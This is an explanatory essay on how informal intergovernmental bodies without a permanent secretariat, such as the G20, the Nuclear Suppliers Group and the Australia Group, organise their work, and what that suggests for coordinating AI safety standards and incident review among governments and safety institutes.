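# International AI safety coordination through meetings of officials without a permanent secretariat

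## What these bodies are and what AI safety would ask of them

An informal intergovernmental organization is a group of states that meet regularly under shared expectations, without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat (a permanent staff employed by the body itself). The G20 is the best-known example, and others have narrower purposes. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on guidelines for nuclear exports, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime do the same for missile parts, and the creditor governments in the Paris Club reschedule the debts of countries that cannot pay. Officials of the member governments do the body's work, during and between meetings, alongside their ordinary jobs.

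Governments now have to decide whether regular meetings of officials, without a permanent secretariat, would be enough for artificial intelligence. Writing shared safety standards for the most capable AI systems seems to need a standing arrangement. So does working out, across competing companies in different countries, what went wrong when such a system caused harm or nearly did. No treaty organization is responsible for either task. Whether regular meetings could handle them depends a good deal on how such meetings have worked elsewhere, which first requires defining what counts as one of these bodies.

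### From a single meeting to a treaty organization

The usual starting point is the work of the political scientists Vabulas and Snidal. *Organization without delegation* (2013) argued that their field had studied treaty organizations closely and neglected the rest. To build a dataset, they later tightened their definition to three conditions in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020): three or more states associate at a high level, they share explicit expectations but have no treaty, and they hold recurrent meetings without a secretariat or headquarters.

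Informal bodies can still set precise expectations. These may appear in a joint statement, a memorandum of understanding or even a document called a charter, as long as it is not legally binding. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, imposes no legal obligations, yet its 35 members follow a common export policy and a detailed list of equipment, software and technology.

These bodies are in the middle of a range of formality set out in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), an early draft of the 2013 article. The table gives the main steps, from least to most formal.

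| Arrangement | What holds it together | Meetings and staff | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off agreement | An oral agreement or communiqué | No independent secretariat | Plaza and Louvre accords on exchange rates |
| Formal consultations | A shared aim of reaching a formal agreement | A limited number of meetings, no independent secretariat | Six-party talks on North Korea |
| Conference series | A shared aim of dialogue among invited guests | A limited number of meetings, borrowed secretariat | Earth Summit, Copenhagen climate conference |
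| Informal intergovernmental organization | Shared expectations among members | Regular meetings, no independent secretariat | G8, G20 |
| Working group inside a treaty organization | A shared specialist subject | A limited number of meetings, reports to the parent's secretariat | UN working groups |
| Formal organization | A treaty | Regular meetings, independent secretariat | World Trade Organization, NATO |
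| Autonomous organization | A treaty | Independent secretariat, central enforcement of rules | European Union |

Vabulas and Snidal caution that the order is rough, because a body can be formal in some respects and informal in others. The distinction between guests and members is still useful. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 belong with the conference series, because each host chooses its own guests.

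For AI, the most important criterion is the rank of the officials who meet. National regulators often meet their foreign counterparts to compare notes and align their practices. Political scientists call such groups transgovernmental networks, and Vabulas and Snidal leave them out of their dataset. To qualify, a body must regularly bring together people who can commit their states politically, such as heads of government, ministers or ambassadors. This rule includes central bank governors but excludes banking supervisors. Lower-ranking officials may still do much of the work in working groups, the smaller groups of experts that prepare texts between full meetings. By this rule, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government bodies that test AI, looks more like a network of regulators than an informal organization. The AI dialogue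 between the United States and China does not qualify because it has only two members.

In practice, the line between informal organizations and lower-level networks is less clear. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal treat them as layers of one arrangement. Leaders meet in an informal organization and decide what they want, and their health, transport or finance departments then deal directly with one another to carry it out. At the Nuclear Security Summits, for example, leaders set an agenda for lower-level networks such as the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. But Vabulas and Snidal use the same Global Initiative to illustrate how an informal organization handles its paperwork, so classifying these bodies takes considerable judgment.

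The rank of the officials at a meeting limits what they can promise. Technical officials can agree on how to run a test, but they cannot commit their governments to act on the result. Rank has much less effect on who circulates the papers, so someone designing a body for AI can learn as much about that from a forum of regulators as from a forum of ministers.

A body can also use someone else's employees and remain informal, as long as the help is temporary and carries no authority. Under Vabulas and Snidal's coding rules, a body does not count as informal if it has a named secretariat with its own permanent address, or permanent staff whom it hires itself rather than receives on loan from members. The Indian Ocean Rim Association is excluded because it has a permanent secretary general who assigns work and manages a budget. The Global Forum on Migration and Development qualifies because it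 has only a small support unit in Geneva, which helps whichever country holds the chair (the member that runs the meetings for a fixed term). The International Organization for Migration houses the unit but does not direct the Forum.

A temporary arrangement can last for decades, however. Vabulas and Snidal count the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as an informal organization for its 47 years, during which it used a secretariat designed for another trade body that was never created. A service contract that members renew every year for decades is hard to tell from a permanent office, however the coding rule classifies it.

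Members of a body without a secretariat can still make decisions together. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker 2024) distinguishes two powers that scholars often conflate. Pooling is how states make collective decisions, and delegation is authorizing an international body to act. Informal organizations have a soft form of pooling, which carries no legal obligation, but no delegation, so members have to carry out their decisions themselves.

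### How many there are

Manulak and Snidal report that the number of informal organizations has grown from 27 to over 140 since 1990. Over the same period, the number of formal organizations rose from 320 to 340 and then stopped increasing.

The figure of 140 appears to match the 149 bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, which includes every informal organization they have identified since the Concert of Europe in 1815, even those that no longer exist. By 2017, 19 had ended and 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. That leaves 94 as a starting point for estimating how many such bodies are active, though some of these may be close to dormant, since Vabulas and Snidal declare a body dead only after ten years without activity.

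The total also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. The 2011 draft listed 29 bodies. For the later dataset, Vabulas and Snidal started with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, followed leads from one group to the next and asked experts. They found five times as many bodies, plus 235 that nearly qualified. They warn that they were more likely to find bodies with many members, a good website or a base in rich countries.

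Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, used a different test. He counted bodies that states had founded by a non-binding agreement, and he did not exclude those with a small secretariat. He found 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005. His definition and Vabulas and Snidal's differ on the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering. Roger offers it as a striking case of an informal organization because, under its terms of reference, its authority does not come from a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal name what seems to be the same group as an example of a body with a secretariat but no treaty, and their dataset excludes such hybrids.

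Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, attribute part of the problem to the data most researchers use, which include only bodies with a legally binding founding agreement. In those data, governments seem to have lost interest in founding organizations from the late 1970s. Roger's count, which adds informal organizations, shows that governments kept founding organizations at roughly the old rate but changed the type they founded. Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, put the informal share at one third of all international organizations now operating.

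So the number of bodies has grown fairly steeply on either definition, but that growth doesn't measure how well they work.

### Why governments choose this form

The common explanation is that states choose the form that suits the problem. Vabulas and Snidal argue that governments do without a treaty and a staff when they want flexibility, protection of their sovereignty, close control of information, low short-term costs, little bureaucracy, or a way to manage uncertainty in a crisis. No outside official can rule that a member has broken a commitment, and members can revise a guideline without renegotiating a treaty. They often record no votes and leave no documents behind, so they decide what outsiders learn. They can also start quickly because a communiqué needs no ratification.

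The evidence for this is thinner than its popularity suggests. The 2013 article compares paired cases, which can show that the motives are plausible but not how often they operate. In the 2020 dataset, 32 percent of informal organizations deal with security, against 4 percent of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal take this as a sign that states choose informal bodies where autonomy and secrecy matter most. But part of the gap may come from their inclusion rule. They count an informal body only if ministers or people of similar standing attend, which excludes many technical groups. They apply no such filter to formal bodies, which qualify by treaty.

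Manulak and Snidal add that the timing reflects cheaper travel and communication. In 1866 a 780-word telegram from the United States to France cost $19,540.50, about three times the annual salary of the Secretary of State who sent it. When contact between capitals was so expensive, it made sense to post diplomats in one city and give them a permanent staff of experts. Cheap flights, e-mail and video calls have removed much of that need. Manulak and Snidal support this explanation with diplomatic history and one detailed case, the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which governments cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The explanation also fits the dates well, since only 13 of the 149 informal organizations began before 1970.

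Roger's rival explanation starts with domestic politics. Elected politicians, he argues, tend to prefer treaties because they look impressive at home and bind successors. They settle for informal arrangements when too many domestic actors could block ratification. Independent agencies, such as securities regulators, prefer informal arrangements from the start because a treaty would involve legislators and diplomats in their work. If governments then disagree about the form, the more powerful ones get their way. Both domestic politics and unequal power shaped the GATT. American interest groups and a change in Congress in 1948 made the planned International Trade Organization unattainable, so American officials built up the GATT in its place, and European governments that may have wanted something more formal had to go along.

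Roger tested the argument on 90 organizations that 25 OECD countries founded between 1950 and 2005. Using lists of the negotiators, he scored each delegate +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 otherwise, averaged the scores for each country, and weighted the countries by the size of their economies. He measured domestic obstacles with an index of how many actors in a country can veto a policy, weighted the same way. A one-standard-deviation rise in the agency score raised the probability of an informal body by about 20 percent, and a similar rise in veto points raised it by about 13 percent.

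The common explanation did less well in the same test. Uncertainty and urgency had no detectable effect, and a need for confidentiality made an informal body less likely, the opposite of what was predicted. Only the scope for cheating had the predicted effect. Members were more likely to want a formal organization when they had more to gain by breaking the rules.

This is the better of the two tests, but it also has weaknesses. Roger had to infer uncertainty, urgency and secrecy from an organization's subject or from keywords in its yearbook entry, so a failure to find an effect may only reflect crude measurement. Every founding state in the sample was an OECD member, and the test therefore doesn't cover any body that China or India helped to found.

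If governments choose the form that suits the problem, the absence of a secretariat is some evidence that the work does not need one. But if Roger is right, it is hardly evidence at all, because the founders may only have wanted to avoid a fight in the legislature. He worries that many informal bodies suit their problems badly for this reason. Given the state of the evidence, it would be unwise to conclude that a job can be done without staff because governments gave it none.

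### Two tasks for AI safety

A developer here means a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or China's DeepSeek. The developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, decides which safeguards to add, and releases them. It also holds most of the evidence about how the models behave after release. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

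An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Some have since changed their names; the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Institute staff try to get models to do harmful things, sometimes before the models are released, and publish testing methods. Most institutes need developers' consent to access their models and cannot stop a release.

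Shared safety standards would specify what a developer should test for, how to test for it, and what to do about a bad result. They need to be international because models are used across borders. A company can train a model in California and sell access to it in a hundred countries the same week, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. If each institute tests in its own way, nobody can compare the results, and a developer may face conflicting demands. A government that sets a strict standard alone may also fear that it is only putting its own companies at a disadvantage.

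Incident review means working out why an AI system caused serious harm, came close to it, or acted outside the limits set for it, and what others should change. The developer with the logs, the victims and the rented computers may all be in different countries. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault that one company finds may also be present in its competitors' models. But that company has reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, trade secrets and embarrassment, and its government may want to protect it.

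Under the common explanation, the two tasks favor somewhat different kinds of body. Methods of testing AI go out of date quickly, which favors a body that can revise its texts without a treaty. Incident evidence is sensitive, which also favors an informal body on Vabulas and Snidal's account, though not on Roger's figures. But the temptation to hide an incident is a form of opportunism that should push governments toward a formal organization with some independence, the one point on which the theory and Roger's data agree. Incident review therefore looks like the harder task for a body without staff.

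Roger's theory fits AI only in part. The British and American institutes are offices inside government departments rather than independent agencies with autonomy to protect. The difficulty of ratifying treaties is a more likely explanation, at least in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

### The jobs of a secretariat

Governments long cooperated without permanent international staff. Before the League of Nations, as Manulak and Snidal recount, states mostly lent their own officials for international work, and these officials remained partial to the governments that paid them. In the 1920s Eric Drummond, the League's first secretary-general, built an independent international civil service, which later organizations copied. The League's experts wrote the reports that national delegates discussed. A secretariat can also give small states less biased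 information than a large neighbor would, and assemble information that no single government has in full.

A secretariat does eight jobs in its daily work, and a body without one must find someone else to do each job or leave it undone.

1. Calling meetings. Someone fixes the date, settles the agenda and gets the right people into the room, which for AI means engineers as well as diplomats.
2. Drafting. Someone writes the first version of a standard and then reconciles the comments of a dozen governments.
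3. Keeping records. Members need to know what they agreed, in which version, and why they rejected the alternatives.
4. Collecting reports. Members promise to send in test results or accounts of incidents, and someone has to chase the ones who forget.
5. Checking compliance. This means comparing what a member does with what it said it would do, and telling the others.
6. Receiving urgent messages. If a model is misbehaving on a Saturday night, a government that wants to warn the others needs a number that somebody answers.
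7. Briefing new officials. Civil servants change posts every few years, and their successors have to learn what the group has already tried.
8. Speaking for the body. Developers, journalists and governments outside the group want to know what it thinks, and from whom they should hear it.

These tasks differ a good deal in how easily a member government can take them over. A ministry with one or two spare officials can call the meetings and keep the records, and the other members lose little by it. Checking compliance is harder for a member to take over, because it would also be checking itself.

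## Who does the work when there is no secretariat

Bodies without a secretariat usually handle their paperwork in one of four ways. One member government may do it indefinitely while others take turns in the chair. One government may keep both the paperwork and the chair. Both may pass together from member to member, usually every year. Or an existing international organization may lend its staff. *The Importance of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* lists only three types because it treats any reliance on a single state as one type. But the first two arrangements are worth separating because a government that also decides what the group discusses has much more influence than one that only sends out the papers.

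### A fixed point of contact

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments and no general budget, so a few of them volunteer to do the office work. Japan's diplomatic mission to the international organizations in Vienna is the Group's point of contact. It circulates papers, keeps the official record, announces meeting dates and helps the chairs with practical arrangements. The United States runs the system members use to share information, and Germany's export control office hosts the public website. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the Group's guidelines, although the two have no formal link.

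None of this gives Japan control of the texts. A Technical Experts Group meets twice a year to check whether the lists of controlled items are up to date. It sends recommendations to a Consultative Group, which meets three times a year and reports to the annual plenary, where all members take decisions. The chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group usually changes every year and speaks for the group to outside governments and industry. A chart that Kazakhstan used as chair in 2019–20 labels the point of contact "Informal Secretariat", which is a fair description, although the point of contact is not independent.

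*Page 13 from FCO 177-695* (2023), a page from a British Foreign Office file in an online archive, shows how Japan got the job. At a meeting in Warsaw, Japan offered to house the work in its Vienna mission. It asked each of the other governments to name a contact in its own Vienna mission, and it planned a working group to settle the terms of reference. Members could therefore exchange papers through diplomats who were already in Vienna. AI safety institutes have no common city like this, since most of their staff work in their own countries.

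The Group published its first guidelines in 1978 but did not start meeting regularly until 1991. By then it was clear that a country inside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had pursued a secret weapons program, in large part by buying goods that the guidelines did not cover. Blaming the lack of a secretariat would go too far, because any member could have called a meeting, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the list of covered goods was still adequate.

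In the Missile Technology Control Regime, the French foreign ministry does similar work. According to the MTCR, the ministry distributes working papers and holds a monthly meeting in Paris, which officials from the capitals occasionally join. An unclassified American cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) shows how this works. In October 2009, less than three weeks before a plenary in Rio de Janeiro, the State Department sent its embassy in Paris a paper on American brokering controls that it wanted the other members to read before the meeting. It instructed the embassy to give the paper to the French point of contact, who would distribute it to every member and post it on the regime's electronic system. Neither the United States nor France chaired the regime at the time.

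The government that hosts the plenary holds the chair until the next one. Russia hosted in October 2021 and still held the chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the French ministry had the papers. Switzerland took over in October 2022, when more than 210 experts met in Montreux (MTCR, 2022). The handover may have gone ahead for other reasons, but it must help that a hostile or distracted chair doesn't also hold the group's only complete set of files. The monthly meetings are also useful when there is no plenary, as in 2010, 2018 and 2020, according to the regime's list.

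Having one member government handle the group's papers costs the other members very little and provides continuity without giving the host much say over the agenda. The main weakness is dependence on that government, which can lose interest or cut the post. The host also has interests of its own. This is tolerable when the paper is a draft list of missile parts, but a government might hesitate to send details of a fault in its leading AI company's model through a competitor's foreign ministry.

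### A permanent national chair

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials that could go into chemical and biological weapons. Australia called the first meeting in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Australia's foreign minister describes the country as the group's "permanent chair and secretariat" (Wong 2025, *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). The secretariat's address is the foreign ministry in Canberra, so a national office does the group's secretariat work. Membership has grown from 15 countries to 42 countries and the European Union.

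Other members share the cost of hosting, but the chair and the files stay where they are. The Australia Group met in Prague in January 2026 and held its plenary in Paris in June (Australia Group 2026). It will meet next in Bratislava, and France has offered to host the 2027 plenary.

Of the four arrangements, this one probably provides the most continuity, because the people who prepare each meeting remember the disagreements at the last one. It also concentrates influence. For example, when a country applies to join the Australia Group, the members decide, but Australia is involved at every step. Under the group's *Membership* rules, the applicant writes to the Australian chair, who informs the members, asks for their views or puts the matter on the agenda, and then deals with the applicant.

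The members seem content with a permanent chair, perhaps because they mostly agree with one another. The chair's statement of June 2026 condemns at some length the conduct of Russia, which is not a member. The nuclear and missile groups both include Russia and have no permanent chair. Three cases are too few to be sure, but a permanent chair probably suits a coalition better than a group of rivals. An AI body that included both the United States and China would be unlikely to accept either as permanent chair, though it might accept a smaller country.

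The host also needs a reason to keep paying. In her anniversary statement, Wong calls the Group part of her party's "proud legacy". Forty years of national pride can reasonably substitute for a budget line, but a new body cannot count on it.

### A chair that changes every year

In the G20, almost all the work moves from country to country with the presidency, as the G20 calls its chair. The country that holds the presidency hosts the summit and most of the other meetings, sets priorities, prepares draft documents and sends out information. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling 2021), an Oxford thesis, describes in detail how this works. Its author spent several months in a German ministry during Germany's 2017 presidency.

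Hagebölling distinguishes centralization, meaning a stable structure with administrative support, from independence, meaning the ability to act apart from the members. A secretariat normally provides both, but an informal body can be highly centralized and have hardly any independence. According to this theory, such a body can keep negotiations stable, circulate information and help members trade concessions across subjects. It will struggle to raise problems that all its members are neglecting, or to enforce what they have agreed, because both tasks require someone who does not work for a member government.

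The G20 is a good test of how far centralization can go, because its work grew quickly. In 2008, when leaders first met to deal with the financial crisis, 88 percent of their commitments concerned financial regulation, reform of the international financial institutions, economic policy or trade. By 2017 the number of issue areas had tripled, and those original subjects made up 23 percent of commitments. Four working groups had become 18 working groups and task forces. Officials held about a dozen preparatory meetings a year at the start, 65 in 2013 and 114 in 2017.

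Several governments favored a permanent secretariat for the G20. South Korea reportedly suggested an online one in 2010. President Sarkozy of France then proposed a physical one. South Korea, Brazil, Canada and China had some sympathy for the idea, but Japan, Italy and the United States opposed it. In 2011 David Cameron, the British prime minister, suggested a compromise in which the presidency would lead a small team of officials on loan from members. The leaders acknowledged his report and declared that the G20 should remain informal. In 2014 Australia tried to shrink the agenda instead, with little success.

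*The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Hagebölling 2024) identifies three mechanisms that took the place of a secretariat: the troika, the Sherpas and information technology.

A troika consists of the previous, current and next chairs. The G20 has had one since 2002, when it was still a forum for finance ministers, and leaders made it permanent at the same 2011 summit where they chose to stay informal. Its members pass on a lot of practical material, such as the archives, talking points and communications plan that Turkey received when it followed Australia. Governments also lend each other staff, as Britain did when it sent a senior official to Canada before Canada's presidency.

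Sherpas are the leaders' personal representatives, and they usually work in the office of the president or prime minister. They give instructions to the working groups and settle most of the summit text before the leaders arrive. Since 2012 they have met about every two months. The work takes a lot of staff, and Germany more than tripled its Sherpa team for 2017, to well over a dozen officials. Between meetings, members rely on a restricted website that the host country sets up for documents.

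Hagebölling's records for 2017 show about ten meetings a month. Work slowed for a month after the summit, then returned to the normal rate until the next presidency took over. So a change of chair need not halt work every year. But the records count meetings and don't show whether they produced better decisions, and one year under a host as well staffed as Germany is weak evidence of what happens under a poorer one.

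The host pays for most of this work. When Australia hosted the much smaller G20 of 2006, it funded a secretariat in its own Treasury, according to Peter Costello's *Australia’s Hosting of the Group of Twenty (G-20) in 2006* (2005). The secretariat had to prepare one main meeting and four meetings of senior officials, and support Australia's three years in the troika. A country that cannot spare the staff will either decline to host or do the job badly.

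Rotation is fair because no government controls the agenda for long, but each host wants to leave its mark. It is easier to add subjects to the agenda than to remove them, as Australia found in 2014. A troika limits this problem, and other bodies have copied it. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles, set up its first troika in 2026, with Uruguay, Jordan and Ghana, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026).

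### Borrowed staff

The remaining option is to ask an organization that already has staff to do the work. The G7 has no office of its own, so it uses the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to collect the reports that AI companies file under the G7's code of conduct. The OECD also gives technical advice to a forum on surplus steel capacity that came out of the G20, and helps with its meetings. The Budapest Process, a set of talks on migration, uses officials of the International Centre for Migration Policy Development.

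A body can also change who hosts its office. The Clean Energy Ministerial, in which energy ministers meet to promote cleaner technology, began in 2010 with an office in the US Department of Energy. In 2016 the office moved to the International Energy Agency in Paris. This order seems sensible for a new body, because one committed government can start work at once, and an organization can take over once the members know what they need.

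Borrowed staff bring experience and stay on when the chair changes. They answer to an organization rather than to one rival government, but they are only as neutral as that organization. Hagebölling notes that some G20 members regard the OECD as a Western organization, which made its role in steel, a subject of dispute between the United States and China, more contentious. International staff can also develop aims that the members did not intend. The lending organization has its own members and priorities, so an urgent request from the smaller body may have to wait.

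### How the AI summits changed with their hosts

The AI summits have a rotating host but, so far, few of the supporting arrangements that the G20 built around its own. Britain hosted the first, named the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It concentrated on testing the most capable models and on the responsibilities of the companies that make them. South Korea, the host in May 2024, put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) notes that the Seoul texts said little about next steps on the two new subjects, and argues that the success of the process would depend on keeping to safety.

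France widened the agenda at its AI Action Summit in February 2025, which had separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The wider agenda at least gave countries that train no frontier models a reason to attend. The political mood had also changed, so a permanent British chair might have had to broaden the subject too. But in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) identify a problem specific to rotation. The early hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, but later hosts may know less and so may be unable to press companies on technical promises even if they want to.

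The Seoul commitments show how the lack of a secretariat affects follow-up. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so the deadline fell to a host that had not led the negotiations. According to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), three companies had published theirs by November 2024. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule with turning early discussions into firm commitments, and the presence of the world's press probably does add pressure to act by a given date. But the series had no permanent office to send reminders.

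The parts of the process that lasted best had support from outside it, so they did not depend on the next host's enthusiasm. National governments pay for the safety institutes. The British government supported the scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, from the start, and the report has continued under later hosts.

### Proposals for staffing AI coordination

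Most of the proposals date from just before the safety institutes' network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. *Safer together*, an OECD.AI article that draws on a report by the research organization The Future Society, argues that the network needs a central office and compares three versions of one.

The office could rotate among members, as in the G7. This shares the burden and the influence, but priorities may drift and the office loses some institutional memory with each change. It could stay in one country, which makes long-term planning easier but exposes the host to suspicions of bias. Alternatively, the UN or the OECD could house it. That would bring wider legitimacy, legal protections and a regular way of sharing the cost, perhaps in proportion to national income. But procedures would be slower, and the most advanced models might get less attention. According to the article,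 companies would also find it harder to share resources or give access to models through such an organization.

Its example of an office that stays in one country is the World Bank, which is not a very helpful comparison because the Bank rests on a treaty and employs its own staff. Japan's mission in Vienna is much closer to what a network of safety institutes could set up quickly, and it avoids some of the suspicion of bias because other countries hold the chair.

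Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a secretariat with both permanent and rotating members. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would fill a small permanent component. Between one and three other core members would join them for limited periods, and members could set up joint funding to pay for it. This would keep expertise in the secretariat, along with the two most influential governments. Adan and colleagues assume that both governments will remain committed, but the US government renamed its institute and changed its mission in 2025, which suggests that no country's participation can safely be assumed to be permanent. The network, now called NAAIMES, has since made Britain its coordinator.

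Velasco and colleagues write about the summits rather than the network. They recommend a semi-permanent core team that stays through several summits and works with a team appointed by each host. A troika would connect one host to the next. The leading AI countries would choose each host two years ahead from competing bids, and a committee of the same countries would maintain a multi-year plan for the governance of advanced AI. Each host would be free to set a second, broader agenda on AI in the public interest.

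A core team with a set plan would probably have prevented part of the drift after Seoul, because the Paris summit could have added culture and employment without displacing the safety track. The team would remember what the last summit promised, but hosts would keep the final say over what their own summit produces. A host with no interest in safety could therefore follow the plan in the meetings and leave it out of the results.

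France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI as a separate initiative, but the OECD now hosts it and lends it staff.

### An illustrative year for a network of ten

The illustrative figures below show how much work this could involve for a hypothetical network with ten members, two plenaries, three working groups that each meet online ten times a year, and one joint test of an AI model in which eight members take part. A person-day is one official working for one day.

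| Activity | Members' own time | Coordinator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Two plenaries | 3 officials from each of 10 members, 4 days each time: 240 | 30 days for each plenary: 60 |
| Three working groups | 10 experts, 1 day for each of 30 meetings: 300 | 3 days for each meeting: 90 |
| One joint test | 2 engineers from each of 8 members, 20 days: 320 | Agreeing the method, collecting results, editing the report: 50 |
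| Records, reminders and inquiries | None | 1 day a week for 45 weeks: 45 |
| Total person-days | 860 | 245 |

If an official works 220 days a year, the coordinator needs slightly more than one full-time person, and the members together contribute almost four. The office work is therefore a modest part of the total. Even if it takes twice as long as estimated, a single government could cover it with two or three people.

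The table's estimate of 12 person-days per member for each plenary may well be low. The missile regime's 2022 plenary week brought together about six experts for each of its 35 members, or 30 person-days per member if everyone stayed for all five days. At that rate, the members' total would rise from 860 to 1,220 person-days.

The table also leaves out any emergency service. Staffing one desk around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. That is more than four times the coordinator's workload, and it is the only job on the list that an official with spare time can't fit in between meetings.

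If the chair and the coordinating job moved to a new country every year, the outgoing team might spend 15 days explaining the work, two new officials might need 20 days each to learn it, and moving the documents and contact lists might take another five. The handover would then take 60 person-days every year, about a quarter of the coordinator's time.

The delay could matter more. If each working group misses two of its ten meetings a year while the new team settles in, a draft standard that needs ten rounds of comment takes about fifteen months instead of twelve. Three months is a long time for a text on testing AI models. The joint test is also vulnerable, because the new team can't compare this year's results with last year's unless it knows which settings the old team used and why it rejected the others. The settings will be in the report, but the reasons may be known only to an engineer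 who has gone back to other work.

A troika would help with this, but if the previous and next chairs each gave two days a month, they would add 48 person-days a year, nearly as many as the handover itself takes. A fixed point of contact would take less staff time, because the files and the people who understand them stay in place and only the chair has to learn the job. For a network of this size, a coordinator who serves for several years alongside a rotating chair seems the better choice, provided that the members write down what the coordinator may and may not do before they get used to the arrangement.

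## Choosing members and reaching decisions

When a group decides by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, a proposal passes only if no member objects. One government can block a draft because it dislikes a single sentence. Each new member adds another potential veto, so a group has good reason to settle its admission rules and its decision rule together.

### Two ways of admitting members

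The Nuclear Suppliers Group is hard to join. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members agreed in 1993 that they must reach a consensus before inviting a state, which must then accept the export guidelines in full. The group's *Participants* page lists five factors that members consider. An applicant should be able to supply the goods on the control lists, follow the guidelines, have laws that enforce them, support international work against weapons of mass destruction, and belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement. Because these factors are not binding conditions, members can reject a country that meets all five, and no rule determines in advance whether they will admit one that meets only four.

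The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop weapons shipments, admits any state that endorses its principles. A smaller group of operational experts does the detailed work. Endorsement commits a government to very little, because each government decides case by case whether to join an exercise. Vabulas and Snidal report that membership has grown sevenfold and credit the Initiative with significant seizures, but they don't give a count.

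The Initiative can admit new members freely because they have no group decisions to block. A new member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, gets a veto over the common rules and sees which exports the others have refused. But the number of governments in the Initiative is a poor guide to how many would help to stop a ship.

Governments can also follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines without joining the Group. According to the Group, a government does this by writing to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Group's chair then keeps it informed of changes. More governments can therefore adopt the guidelines without gaining a veto, although those that adopt them this way have no vote on what they contain.

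### The exemption for India

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after promising Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. From 1992 its rules barred most nuclear exports to countries like India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed to cooperate on civil nuclear energy, so the United States had to persuade every other member to exempt India.

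A first meeting in August 2008 failed. When the 45 members met again in Vienna on 4 September, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, they wanted to end trade if India tested another weapon and to ban sales of equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions.

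*Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008), reported from Vienna with good access to the Indian delegation, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Germany, which held the chair, had spent a month urging India to restate its non-proliferation policy in its own words. India's foreign minister did so on 5 September, and the objectors then settled for a reference to his statement in the text. Argentina and Brazil got a phrase preserving each member's national position. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided. American diplomats lobbied them through the night, and all four had agreed by the time the meeting resumed at 11 a.m.

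China's role in this is unclear. Pacific Forum (2019) says that Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao and that the Chinese delegation did not attend on the last day. But Varadarajan (2008), in an earlier dispatch, lists China among the governments that made statements at the plenary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's public statement (2008) records only that members adopted the text by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision was met with complete silence and that many governments had felt some American pressure. Consensus requires only that nobody objects at the end, so a government can let a decision pass without agreeing with it.

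The objectors did secure a requirement that the Group meet if any member thinks circumstances require it. But ending trade with India would take another consensus, so a single state could prevent it. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become void if India tested a weapon, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These statements are in the Group's records, but they don't bind anyone else. American law is a firmer safeguard because it ends American nuclear trade with India after a test unless the president intervenes.

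Because decisions required consensus, once India's exemption was adopted, any member could block its repeal, just as any member could have blocked its adoption. With an expiry date, India's supporters would have needed a new consensus to renew the exemption. For the same reason, a body that grants exemptions from AI testing standards should probably give them expiry dates.

### The blocked application

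India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, applied a few days later. The American and Indian governments lobbied hard for India's bid, but members meeting in Seoul that June could not agree (Kimball, 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). They promised only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*).

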